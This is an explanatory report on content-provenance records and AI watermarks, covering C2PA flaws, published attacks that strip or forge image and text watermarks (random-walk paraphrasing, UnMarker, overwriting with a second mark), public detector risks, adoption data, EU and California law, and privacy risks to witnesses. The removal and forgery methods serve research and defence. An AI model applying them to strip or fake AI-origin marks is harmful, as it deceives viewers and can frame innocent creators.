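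| Contradictory validators | Test them on the same files before approval | Genuinely ambiguous files |
| Hijacked phones | Sign inside the sensor | Millions of phones already sold |
| Recapture | Measure depth and look for signs of a screen | Better screens and repeated attempts |
| Undisclosed AI origin | Compare the manifest with any watermark | Generators that add no watermark |
| Trivial AI edits | Show the original and the edited area | Viewers who see only the label |

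The first four are ordinary faults in a young standard. The information needed to catch each one already exists, and C2PA could require software to use it. Browser makers spent years making similar repairs to their own certificate system. Hijacked phones are also an engineering problem, but fixing it is slow and expensive because it lasts until people replace their phones.

The bottom three deceptions are different because they depend on information that isn't in the signed file. A signature can't show that the camera was pointing at a monitor or that the signer left out an inconvenient fact, and people can misread a two-word label even when the record is correct. Engineers can make these deceptions harder, but viewers will always have to judge the signer and the scene as well as the signature.

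Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until C2PA fixes the flaws they found. This is good advice for a court that would treat a green tick as proof, but it is too strict for an editor who uses the record as one clue among several. She can ask the photographer for the original file, force a revocation check, and compare the recorded time and place with other people's pictures of the same street, but someone scrolling past the photograph won't do any of this.

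## Whether watermarks can be removed or faked

An attacker can remove a watermark by changing the content until the detector stops finding the pattern, without spoiling it for the people he wants to deceive. He doesn't need a key or a device he can fool, as he would to forge a signed record. A better watermark makes removal harder, but there is a proof that, under fairly mild assumptions, no watermark can prevent it.

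### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as cropping an image or replacing a few words. A strong one would survive anything an attacker with limited computing power could do without making the content noticeably worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold, even when the attacker doesn't know the key or the watermarking scheme.

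Suppose a student has a watermarked essay from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' first assumption is that he has a "quality oracle", a way to tell whether another version of the essay is as good. A chatbot that grades essays could serve as one, since judging an essay is usually no harder than writing it.

The second assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes to an essay, and that some fixed share of them don't lower its quality. A series of these harmless changes must also be able to turn any good essay into any other. The paper calls the source of the changes a perturbation oracle, and a small language model can act as one by blanking out a few words and filling the gap.

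In the attack, the student makes a random change, keeps it if the grade holds up, undoes it if the grade drops, and repeats. This is a random walk, and after enough steps its position hardly depends on where it began.

The conclusion follows from the need to avoid false positives. A detector that seldom flags human writing can flag only a small share of all possible good essays. The student's walk does not depend on the key and ends at what is in effect a random good essay, so his final version is about as likely to test positive as an essay the chatbot never touched. Reducing the detector's false positives therefore also reduces his chance of being caught.

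If p is the false-positive rate, the basic theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − p)/2, or 45% when p is 10%. The rate is halved because the basic theorem covers only starting texts of at least median quality. If the walk also works for poorer texts, the success rate is close to 1 − p. The number of changes the attacker must try grows with the length of the walk divided by the share of changes that don't lower the text's quality.

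### Where the assumptions may fail

The second assumption is easier to doubt. If a question has exactly one right answer, the student can't change it without making it wrong, but the company can't watermark it either. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that both the watermark and the attack need many good alternatives.

Even if there are many good outputs, though, an attacker may not be able to get from one to another through small edits. Changing one rhyming word in a sonnet usually breaks the rhyme, so an attacker might have to replace two lines at once. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the walk takes. If it took a billion steps, the watermark would be safe in practice.

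The first assumption depends on how good the judge is, because a judge that misses factual errors would let the essay drift into nonsense. The attack also preserves quality but not necessarily meaning. That is enough for the student, who will accept any essay that would get the same grade, and for a propagandist who needs a picture of any flood. It is less useful to a forger who has to keep every name and figure in a fake memo unchanged.

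Zhang and colleagues expect better AI to help the attacker. They imagine asking a model for an answer that also meets an arbitrary mathematical condition so strict that only one good answer qualifies. The model would then have no other good answers to choose from, so it couldn't embed a watermark through its choice. Models in 2023 couldn't follow instructions like that.

The walk was also tested in practice. Llama 2, an open language model, continued news articles for 200 tokens under three different watermarks. A much weaker model then proposed changes to the text, and other models judged those changes.

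| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Unigram, a variant built to resist editing | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| EXP, which preserves the model's probabilities | 3.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-4, which wasn't used in the attack, compared the texts before and after. Its comparisons favored the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. When the weaker model wrote the articles by itself, they favored Llama's version every time, so a program can remove the watermark from text that it couldn't have written.

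With an average z-score of 1.6, many of the altered texts would still exceed 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Few would come near 4, the threshold a company would need before accusing anyone.

The same method worked on two image watermarks when a model repainted small squares of each picture. Zhang and colleagues call this result preliminary because the repainting model wasn't much weaker than the one that made the pictures.

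### Tests on pictures

Researchers have found faster ways to attack image watermarks than a random walk. University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes one, a program called UnMarker. Its designers reasoned that a watermark has to be invisible and survive ordinary handling, so it must be in the image's spectrum, the way brightness varies from pixel to pixel. UnMarker looks for unusual frequencies and disturbs them. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), which proposes a defence, explains that UnMarker uses a second method for marks in the smoother parts of an image, shifting whole groups of neighbouring pixels together.

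UnMarker worked more than half the time, including against SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, and it didn't need to know where a picture came from. *DeMark* (2026), which presents a competing attack, reports that UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes up to five minutes of computing per image. That delay would deter someone posting thousands of pictures, but not someone posting a single fake before an election.

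General-purpose image models can also remove some watermarks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) repeated part of UnMarker's evaluation with pictures from 100 prompts, using general-purpose models to redraw them. OpenAI's GPT-4o was better than UnMarker at removing a watermark called Tree-Ring when the pictures weren't cropped. When UnMarker also cropped them by 10%, the detector found 18% of the marks, compared with 56% after GPT-4o.

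GPT-4o is now less useful to a forger who wants to remove an AI watermark, because OpenAI adds SynthID to the images its tools produce. The forger would only replace one AI watermark with another. Using a model that runs on the forger's own computer would avoid this problem.

In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) studied what happens when someone adds a second watermark on top of the first. They note that adding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same task, since each means making a tiny change that flips a detector's result. They tested six watermarks against eight target watermarks on two sets of pictures, for 96 combinations. They assumed the attacker was an average internet user who could run a free watermarking program but knew nothing about the key.

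Five of the eight victims fell to a detection rate near zero, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These included Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and Pixel Seal. Two others, ZoDiac and RoSteALS, never fell below 50%. The second watermark did less than half as much visible damage as the strongest of the older attacks. (Pixel Seal is the watermark that Nemecek and colleagues used to test their joint check of manifests and watermarks.)

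An attacker does better if he knows which watermark he is facing. Bulychev and colleagues cite "Erasing the Invisible", a removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, where attacks that used knowledge of the method beat those that didn't. The researchers also trained a program to identify the watermark from the picture alone, and it was right 88% to 95% of the time, so companies may not be able to keep the method secret.

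The experiments didn't include SynthID. Overwriting a SynthID mark with another SynthID mark would gain a forger little, since the picture would still test as AI-made. Overwriting it with a different watermark might damage it, but the experiments can't show that.

Researchers are still publishing new attacks and defences. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) aims for a universal attack that needs only one watermarked image, while the defence against UnMarker mentioned above combines a mark in the image's fine detail with one in its smoother parts. Schemes that resist only earlier attacks are weak watermarks in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but may still be useful.

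### Has anyone broken SynthID?

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark and found ways to strip it from generated pictures and insert it into other work. Google said this wasn't true. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed answers "Kind of, but not really."

Programmers who looked at the published code objected more specifically that it measured its success with its own detector, not Google's. If the developer had misunderstood part of the watermark, his detector could have missed the same part, and a picture he thought was clean might still have tested positive in Gemini. Some of them still found his observations interesting, particularly that parts of the pattern repeat across images and depend on the resolution. The repetition makes the pattern easier to study, but Google could respond by changing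 it.

Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) appeared three months later. *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French summary, highlights SynthID's resistance to editing and compression.

This is compatible with UnMarker's success rate of over 50%, because the two results concern different kinds of alteration. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google meant the mark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, which are things people do to pictures anyway, whereas UnMarker is a program written to destroy watermarks. Google conceded as early as 2023 that SynthID "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations", as quoted in the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. Researchers at that university had just reported breaking every image watermark then available.

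The April claim remains unproven. The Waterloo result is the better evidence that a determined attacker can remove SynthID from a picture, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed today, because Google can revise the watermark.

### Rewording a text

Watermarks are easier to remove from text, because they are in the choice of words, which anyone can change. Before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their schemes, Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, expected them to hide unusual characters in the text instead, which a very short program could delete. The companies' statistical watermarks are harder to remove than that, but rewording still weakens them quickly.

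The key's numbers for each token depend on the few tokens before it, so replacing one word also makes the detector compute the wrong numbers for the next few tokens. Suppose the numbers depend on the last four tokens and a paraphraser replaces a quarter of all tokens at random. A token keeps its signal only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75^5, or about 24%. A 200-token passage that scored z = 4 before paraphrasing would score about 1 afterward. A paraphrased passage would have to be about 3,550 tokens long to score 4.

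OpenAI similarly reported that detection of textGrain fell to 17% after 25% of the words had changed. A *Nature* editorial on the text version of SynthID, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, said it was "comparatively easy for a determined individual to remove a watermark".

Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, go further and report an attack that completely breaks SynthID-Text. They prove that one way of scoring a text, averaging the key's numbers over every round of the tournament, becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. A plausible reason is that each round uses up some of the randomness in the model's choice, so later rounds carry a weaker signal and dilute the average. A detector that gave the early rounds more weight might not have this weakness.

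Rewording also weakens Claude's version of SynthID-Text, so any paraphrasing program can be used to strip Claude's watermark, even if its makers don't advertise it for that. Someone who wants unmarked text has to avoid paraphrasers that add their own watermarks. Asking ChatGPT in Europe to reword Claude's essay, for example, may replace Anthropic's watermark with OpenAI's, while an open model run on a laptop would leave neither.

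### False marks on human work

An attacker can also put an AI watermark on something a person made. Bulychev and colleagues found that when they added a second watermark to an already watermarked picture, the second was usually perfectly readable. They worry mostly about ownership, since whoever marks a picture last can claim to have made it. But the same programs work on real photographs, so if a generator uses a watermark that anyone can run, anyone can make the flood photograph test as that generator's work. With SynthID, an attacker can add a genuine watermark by making a trivial edit in one of Google's AI tools.

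Keeping the key secret prevents the simplest forgeries, but an attacker may still be able to copy a watermark from one picture to another. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) tests this attack, among others. Its design gives the issuer control of both the key and a register of every picture it has issued, so a copied watermark can't make an edited picture count as newly issued. Such a register suits a photo agency better than a company whose users make millions of pictures a day.

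Detectors also make mistakes with no attacker involved. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. (The politicians may have been honest and still wrong, if a photo app had made small AI corrections.)

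Some of the errors come from the chatbot that reports the result. In January The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first said that the picture carried marks of Google's AI tools, but in a later test it said that Google's AI hadn't made the picture. In July Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file in a conversation after the user uploaded another, so a real picture checked after an AI one would have been reported as AI-made. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

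For the person accused, a false watermark is much worse than a missing one because it is evidence against them. A fake whose watermark has been removed joins the billions of files in which a detector finds no watermark, and a careful editor already knows not to trust a file just because it has none. A photographer can't examine a false watermark on her picture because Google holds the key, and she may be unable to show how it got there unless she signed the original or kept the raw file.

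Forgery also limits how much a positive result can prove. Suppose the chance of an accidental match is one in a billion, but attackers add a watermark to one in 200 of the authentic pictures that become controversial. A positive result is then at most 200 times as likely for a fake as for a real photograph, however rare accidental matches are. If only one accused photographer in a hundred had faked her picture, about a third of those with a positive result would be innocent.

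### The trouble with a public detector

Google opened its detector to everybody on 7 October 2026, as announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Before then, ordinary users mostly had to ask Gemini. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) puts the traffic across Google's services at more than a million requests a day.

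A public detector lets the photographer's doubters check her picture themselves, but it also lets a forger test his fakes. Suppose each altered version of a fake has a 10% chance of escaping detection. A forger without access to the detector has to post one version without knowing whether it will be caught. If he can test 30 versions first, and the attempts are independent, he has a 96% chance of finding at least one that escapes. Someone planting a false mark also benefits, because he can confirm that it works before he accuses anybody.

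Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google has taken some precautions. It bars bulk queries and deletes uploads after returning the result, though it keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. Barring bulk queries would stop an attack that needs thousands of answers, but 30 uploads over a week look like ordinary use.

A correct detector result can still mislead people. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) calls Google's detector a trap because a forger can use a clean result as a certificate of authenticity. A forger who uses a generator that SynthID doesn't cover has no SynthID watermark to remove. He can post the fake with a screenshot of Google's page, and many viewers won't know that "no watermark found" applies to only four companies' products.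 In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) also fears that these tools could create a false sense of confidence.

The alternative is to restrict access to the detector, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for text. This hampers attackers, but an accused writer must then rely on somebody else to run the test. The restriction may also not last. Goedecke expected EU rules eventually to require free checks for every citizen, which would help people remove watermarks from text, as Google's policy now does for images.

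### Generators that never add a mark

A forger can avoid watermarks by choosing a model that doesn't add them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it privately. Voss notes that Google's detector doesn't cover most open-source models.

A developer has few ways to watermark the text of an open-weight model, because the software that draws each token and adds the watermark isn't part of the weights. Whoever runs the model can replace that software with a version that doesn't add one. They can also skip an image watermark if a separate program adds it after the picture is finished.

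Stable Signature retrains the part of an image generator that turns the model's internal data into pixels, so that the generated images carry the mark without a separate step. This would catch users who don't know the mark is there. But a user who has all the weights can retrain or replace that part, or attack the finished picture as UnMarker does.

### Most people don't bother

People who build watermarks know most of this. Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told Ars Technica, "A technology like this will always be attacked" (*Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*). Their reply is that most people who post AI pictures aren't attackers. Ars Technica reports that Google's tools alone had made more than 100 billion images and videos by the spring of 2026, and hardly anyone will run a removal program on a picture made for fun.

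Some hoaxers are careless too. In mid-2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated while people were speculating about his health. Its SynthID watermark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms, and exposed the hoax. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* says the watermark "worked exactly as designed".

We can't tell from one case how many hoaxers are careless, and nobody seems to have measured it. If 70% of fakes came from generators that add watermarks, and 90% of those were posted with the marks intact, a perfect detector would find 63% of all fakes. The 37% it missed would include most of the fakes made by people who had planned ahead. Removal may also become easier, since it takes only one programmer to turn an attack into a one-click tool.

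Zhang and colleagues similarly see uses for weak watermarks, though their paper rules out strong ones. AI companies can use weak watermarks to keep machine-made text and pictures out of their training data, where nobody has much reason to cheat. A watermark also makes cheating and misinformation somewhat harder, and it can trace exact copies. A teacher could reasonably treat a positive result as a reason to talk to a student, but should want drafts or other evidence before punishing anyone.

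## Whether companies, platforms and creators will adopt them

In July 2026 IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, crawled news websites around the world for C2PA manifests and found them in 15 of 6,845 pictures, or 0.22%. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists six signed by OpenAI, four by IPTC itself, three by Adobe and two by the design company Canva. IPTC's four were on its own website, which leaves 11 on news sites, none of them in Western Europe or North America. OpenAI signed six of those 11, so more than half of the manifests found on news sites marked AI-generated images. No camera maker was among the signers, although Adobe's manifests could contain a camera's manifest from an earlier step.

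The figure measures what reaches readers, not how many photographers sign their pictures. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher on a chosen list and checks only the lead picture in each. It doesn't visit social media. The crawl can't show whether a publisher removed a manifest or never had one, and some sites may send crawlers different files from the ones people see. But lead pictures are the most likely to come from an agency with their metadata intact, so other pictures on news sites probably carry manifests no more often.

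The share of pictures with a manifest more than doubled between July and 1 November. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that the November crawl examined 7,350 pictures from 477 sites in 122 countries and found manifests in 0.54% of them, or about 40. But each site can contribute up to 20 pictures, so two publishers that had just started using manifests could account for the whole increase.

Manifests have to get through the same publishing systems as older kinds of metadata, which are a discouraging precedent. A photographer can put her name, a caption and a copyright notice in a picture file without any cryptography. Yet in September 2026, IPTC found no embedded metadata in 89.3% of the pictures it checked. The company IMATAG had put the share at 80% in 2018. Some publishers have improved, notably USA Today, where the share of pictures with a credit rose from 0% in 2019 to 95%, but at The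 Washington Post it fell from 31% to 0%. Over four crawls in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and 18 went from some to none.

### Who signs, and who shows it

Membership figures look much better. C2PA's *News* (2026) claims more than 6,000 members and affiliates with "live applications" of Content Credentials. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. But a company can join without showing credentials to anyone, and only 54 products had passed the conformance programme by May.

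Camera makers started early but have moved slowly. According to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. Phones matter more because far more people carry one, but manufacturers differ on which photos to sign. The Pixel 10 signs photos by default and the iPhone 18 Pro only on request, while Samsung's Galaxy S25, launched in early 2025, added a record only if the owner had edited the picture with AI. PetaPixel called Samsung's approach backward because photographers who hadn't used AI had no record to show anyone who doubted their pictures.

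PetaPixel also spent two weeks in 2025 using a browser extension that displays Content Credentials on web pages. It found the extension "mostly useless" because hardly any published photographs had credentials.

Some broadcasters have gone beyond trials. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC calls it the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. French viewers can check the signed bulletins on a special page of its website, but someone who sees a clip elsewhere and wants to check it has to know that the page exists. At the Tokyo summit in October, a Japanese broadcaster said that it had been using C2PA in production for a year, according to IPTC (2026).

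To adopt provenance records, a social media platform must read them, keep them when it resizes files, and show them. YouTube shows a label for camera-captured video, though Buchanan fooled it. Many other sites show nothing. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms check and display manifests by default.

### Everyone is waiting for someone else

When PetaPixel asked the camera manufacturers why they were so hesitant, many said they were waiting for news publishers to use the system. The publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

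Camera makers, newsrooms and platforms are each sensibly reluctant to adopt provenance records first, because most of the benefit of joining comes from the others who have joined. Suppose that 20% of press photographs are signed at capture, half of newsrooms and 30% of platforms preserve the record, and one reader in 20 looks at it. Multiplying these gives 0.15%, so about 15 in every 10,000 readers see a photograph's record. A newsroom that goes from preserving half of its records to preserving all of them pays for new software and reaches another 15. If 90% of cameras and 90% of platforms already took part, the same work would reach about 200 more.

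Camera makers that offer signing pay for secure hardware, certificates and staff to deal with forgeries. They recover these costs only if buyers choose a camera for its signatures. News agencies might, but few people buying a holiday camera would. Signing also puts a manufacturer's reputation at risk, as Nikon discovered with the Z6 III, and a company can avoid that risk by not offering it.

Newsrooms have a better reason to adopt C2PA without waiting for others. Media City Bergen's *Reynir Report Fall 2025* (2025) points out that they can use it to check material as it arrives, which helps editors even if readers never see a credential. This also explains why much of the practical work so far has been between camera makers, agencies and broadcasters, who have contracts with each other and can agree on what to preserve. The other benefit in the report, getting credit for a clip on somebody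 else's platform, is lost if the platform strips the credential.

Marking their output costs AI companies little, but other people get most of the benefit. A company that marks its output when others don't may also lose customers who want to pass that output off as their own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that many image tools have little incentive to follow OpenAI. A small company that sells its pictures as undetectable has an incentive to leave them unmarked.

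Platforms remove metadata for ordinary reasons. Smaller files load faster and cost less to deliver, metadata can reveal where somebody lives, and deleting everything is simpler than deciding which fields are safe. A platform that keeps provenance records has to explain them to users and handle complaints when a label is wrong, and it can't easily charge for any of this. Many publishers lose metadata without deciding to, because the outside networks that deliver their images strip it while automatically resizing them.

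Signing takes almost no effort from ordinary users if the phone does it by default, but they rarely benefit from it, because nobody disputes most photographs. A person who films a flood once in her life won't have turned on a special signing mode beforehand, so whether her video has a record depends almost entirely on whether the manufacturer made signing the default.

### What a missing credential tells you

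PetaPixel argued that once all real photographs are signed, nobody should trust a photograph without a credential. We can calculate what share of real photographs would have to be signed for that rule to work.

Let g be the share of pictures that are genuine, and s the share of genuine pictures that reach the viewer with a valid camera signature. If no fake has such a signature, then

P(genuine | unsigned) = g(1 − s) / [g(1 − s) + (1 − g)]

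If 900 of 1,000 pictures are genuine and half of those 900 are signed, 450 genuine pictures and 100 fakes remain unsigned, so an unsigned picture has a 0.82 probability of being genuine. If 90% of the genuine pictures are signed, 90 remain unsigned alongside the 100 fakes, and the probability falls to 0.47. If 99% are signed, only nine remain, and the probability falls to 0.08.

An unsigned picture is more likely fake than genuine only when s passes 89%. If 99% of all pictures were genuine, that threshold would rise to about 99%, because the larger the share of genuine pictures, the higher s must be before a missing signature is suspicious. Current adoption is far below both figures. Even if all the manifests in IPTC's November crawl had come from cameras, a missing one would lower the probability that a picture is genuine only from 90% to 89.95%.

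Universal signing wouldn't be enough, because s counts only the signatures that reach the viewer. If platforms and publishers preserved 90% of the records, the best possible result would be the 0.47 case, which is close to a coin toss.

Suppose that, of a million pictures, 900,000 are genuine and 100,000 are fake, and that one fake in 1,000 gets a valid camera signature. There are then 100 signed fakes. The share of signed pictures that are fake depends on how many of the genuine ones are signed.

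| Genuine pictures signed | Chance that an unsigned picture is genuine | Signed pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 1 in 91 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1 in 8,900 |

In the first row, genuine and fake pictures are equally likely to have a signature, so a signed picture is no more trustworthy than any other. A forgery rate that hardly matters in a mature system can therefore ruin a young one. Few photographs are signed now, and validators ignore revocation, so this is a bad time to be careless about forged signatures.

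The forgery rate probably wouldn't stay constant, though. A forger has little reason to get a signature while unsigned pictures are normal. Once people distrust unsigned pictures, a valid signature is worth much more to him, so he has reason to put more into getting one. Even at 99%, 9,000 genuine pictures in the million would be unsigned, and some would belong to people who can't sign or are afraid to. Young and colleagues want the industry to agree on display choices that keep people from discrediting such pictures.

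### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. It requires their systems' output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", according to the text quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty covers images, audio, video and text, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50* lists source code and short sequences of characters among the exemptions.

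Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text rule has a large exception. A newspaper needn't disclose AI-written text if a person reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

In July, shortly before these duties took effect, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this amendment created the grace period for older systems, which has just expired. Nobody has to mark pictures that were already public before August.

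The Act leaves the marking method open, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in June, gives the details. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) says the Code calls for at least two layers of marking for most content because no single technique meets all the legal requirements. One layer is a signed and timestamped record, where the format allows it. The other is an imperceptible watermark, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, but a fuller history of the file is optional, as IPTC (2026) interprets the Code.

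Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and prove in some other way that they do. *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) warns that they may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and answer more requests for information. This pressure is fairly gentle, but the number of signatories grew from about 190 in July to 266 by 18 November (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list doesn't include xAI or Midjourney, whose image generators are well known, though they may be complying with the law in other ways.

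Article 50 covers the second camp's programme but omits most of the first camp's. It does not require camera makers to sign real photographs or social media sites to preserve manifests.

### What California law requires

*AB 2713* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes California's three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label much of the real content as real, and show the labels online. The legislature has developed this plan through four acts since 2024, two of which became law on 30 September 2026.

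The duties for AI companies began on 2 August 2026. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the file. The original rules applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. One of the September acts removed that threshold with immediate effect, so the rules now also cover a hobbyist's public image generator. The text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026) requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Companies will need that qualification because of the proof that no watermark can withstand every attack.

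From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add these disclosures. This rule only partly closes the gap left by open-weight models, because users can still remove the marking code.

The duties for large platforms start on the same day and apply to social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. The version in CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026) requires these platforms to detect provenance data, tell users whether a file came from an AI system or a capture device, and let them inspect the record. Platforms may not "knowingly strip" the data where keeping it is technically feasible. They can satisfy the inspection rule by linking to someone else's website, but I expect many readers will never open the link.

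A platform that keeps a picture's manifest but resizes the picture still breaks the hard binding. One picture in IPTC's July crawl had a manifest that no longer matched its bytes. The platform could add and sign a manifest for the smaller version, as the newspaper's editing software did, but the act doesn't explicitly require it to.

The rules also changed after copyright owners privately raised fears of piracy. The earlier version allowed a platform to comply by letting users download a picture with its record. Under the revised version, users can download the record alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to a different picture.

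The last requirements to take effect under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) cover cameras, phones and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, manufacturers must embed a hidden disclosure by default, giving the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The section on cameras says the disclosure must follow widely adopted specifications, but doesn't say it must be signed or hard to remove. Cameras have recorded their make, model and time in ordinary metadata for decades. A manufacturer could argue that this metadata already complies, but anyone can edit it, so relying on it would defeat the purpose of the law.

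| | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | California's AI transparency law |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Mark images, audio, video and text since 2 August 2026; older systems since 2 December | Hidden disclosure in images, audio and video since 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations publishing AI content | Disclose deepfakes and some text | No duty |
| Model download sites | No separate duty | No systems known to lack disclosures, from 2027 |
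| Large platforms | No duty to preserve records | Detect, show and preserve, from 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and phones | No duty | Disclosure by default on new devices, from 2028 |

### Whether the law is enough

A legal duty makes sense when participants are waiting for each other to act, since each then knows that the others must act too. It has worked best on AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic began marking text only when European law required it. There are few large providers, marking costs them little, and Europe can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the enforcement bodies are still building up their capacity, according to The Next Web, and the providers least likely to comply are also the hardest to find.

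California's threat to platforms is much weaker. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only the days, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which might be less than the cost of complying. The total could be enormous if a court also counted every picture stripped of its credentials, but no court has yet ruled on how to count violations. Only public authorities can sue. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that there is no private right of action, so a photographer can't sue a site under this law for removing her credentials.

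California's platform rules wouldn't require any change at the publishers IPTC crawls, because a newspaper's own site isn't a social network, file-sharing service, messaging service or search engine. The 0.54% figure can rise only if publishers choose to raise it, or if their suppliers start preserving manifests for other customers and then do the same for publishers.

The industry groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the 2025 act, arguing that provenance and watermarking are too immature for prescriptive rules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 853*. They have an interest in saying so, but security research gives them some support. Young and colleagues suggest raising the legal requirements gradually as the methods improve. That seems right for the labels platforms show the public, since a badly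 designed label can mislead millions of people. But the methods' immaturity is a poor reason to let platforms keep deleting provenance records, because nobody can check or improve a deleted record.

Cameras will take the longest, whatever the courts decide. Suppose every new device sold anywhere from January 2028 signs its pictures, none sold before then does, and a quarter of the remaining older devices go out of use each year. Half of the devices in use would sign by the middle of 2030. If people took the same number of pictures with each device and nine pictures in ten were genuine, the share of genuine pictures that are signed would pass 89% in about August 2035. Above that share, an unsigned picture is more likely fake than genuine. This assumes every platform and newspaper preserves every signature.

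## What authentication costs in privacy, and who is left out

As more honest people sign their pictures, unsigned ones look more suspicious. Witnesses who would rather not sign then face growing pressure to do so, and they need to know what the provenance record would reveal about them.

### The name in the file

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes seven scenarios in which provenance records expose people. About thirty experts reviewed it before its launch in July 2026, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026). Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one scenario, about a documentary filmmaker, at length.

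A filmmaker uses C2PA in her production software because her distributors abroad require it. By default, the software attaches the name, email address and country she entered at installation to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. Near the end of production, she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad without signing her message, but the file still contains her name, email address and country.

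WITNESS invented the filmmaker, so her story shows how a record could expose someone but not how often it happens. Its technical details are realistic, though. The World Privacy Forum's technical review, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), explains that C2PA removed statements about identified people from its core standard in January 2024. A month later, developers set up a separate group to write an optional identity extension. Software that uses the extension can take verified names from driving licences or social media accounts and attach them to a file. C2PA's guidance tells developers to get the creator's clear consent before collecting data, but the World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA can't enforce it.

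Ordinary metadata can contain a name too, but anyone could have typed it in. The filmmaker would find it much harder to disown a name that her own software had signed.

### Identifying someone without a name

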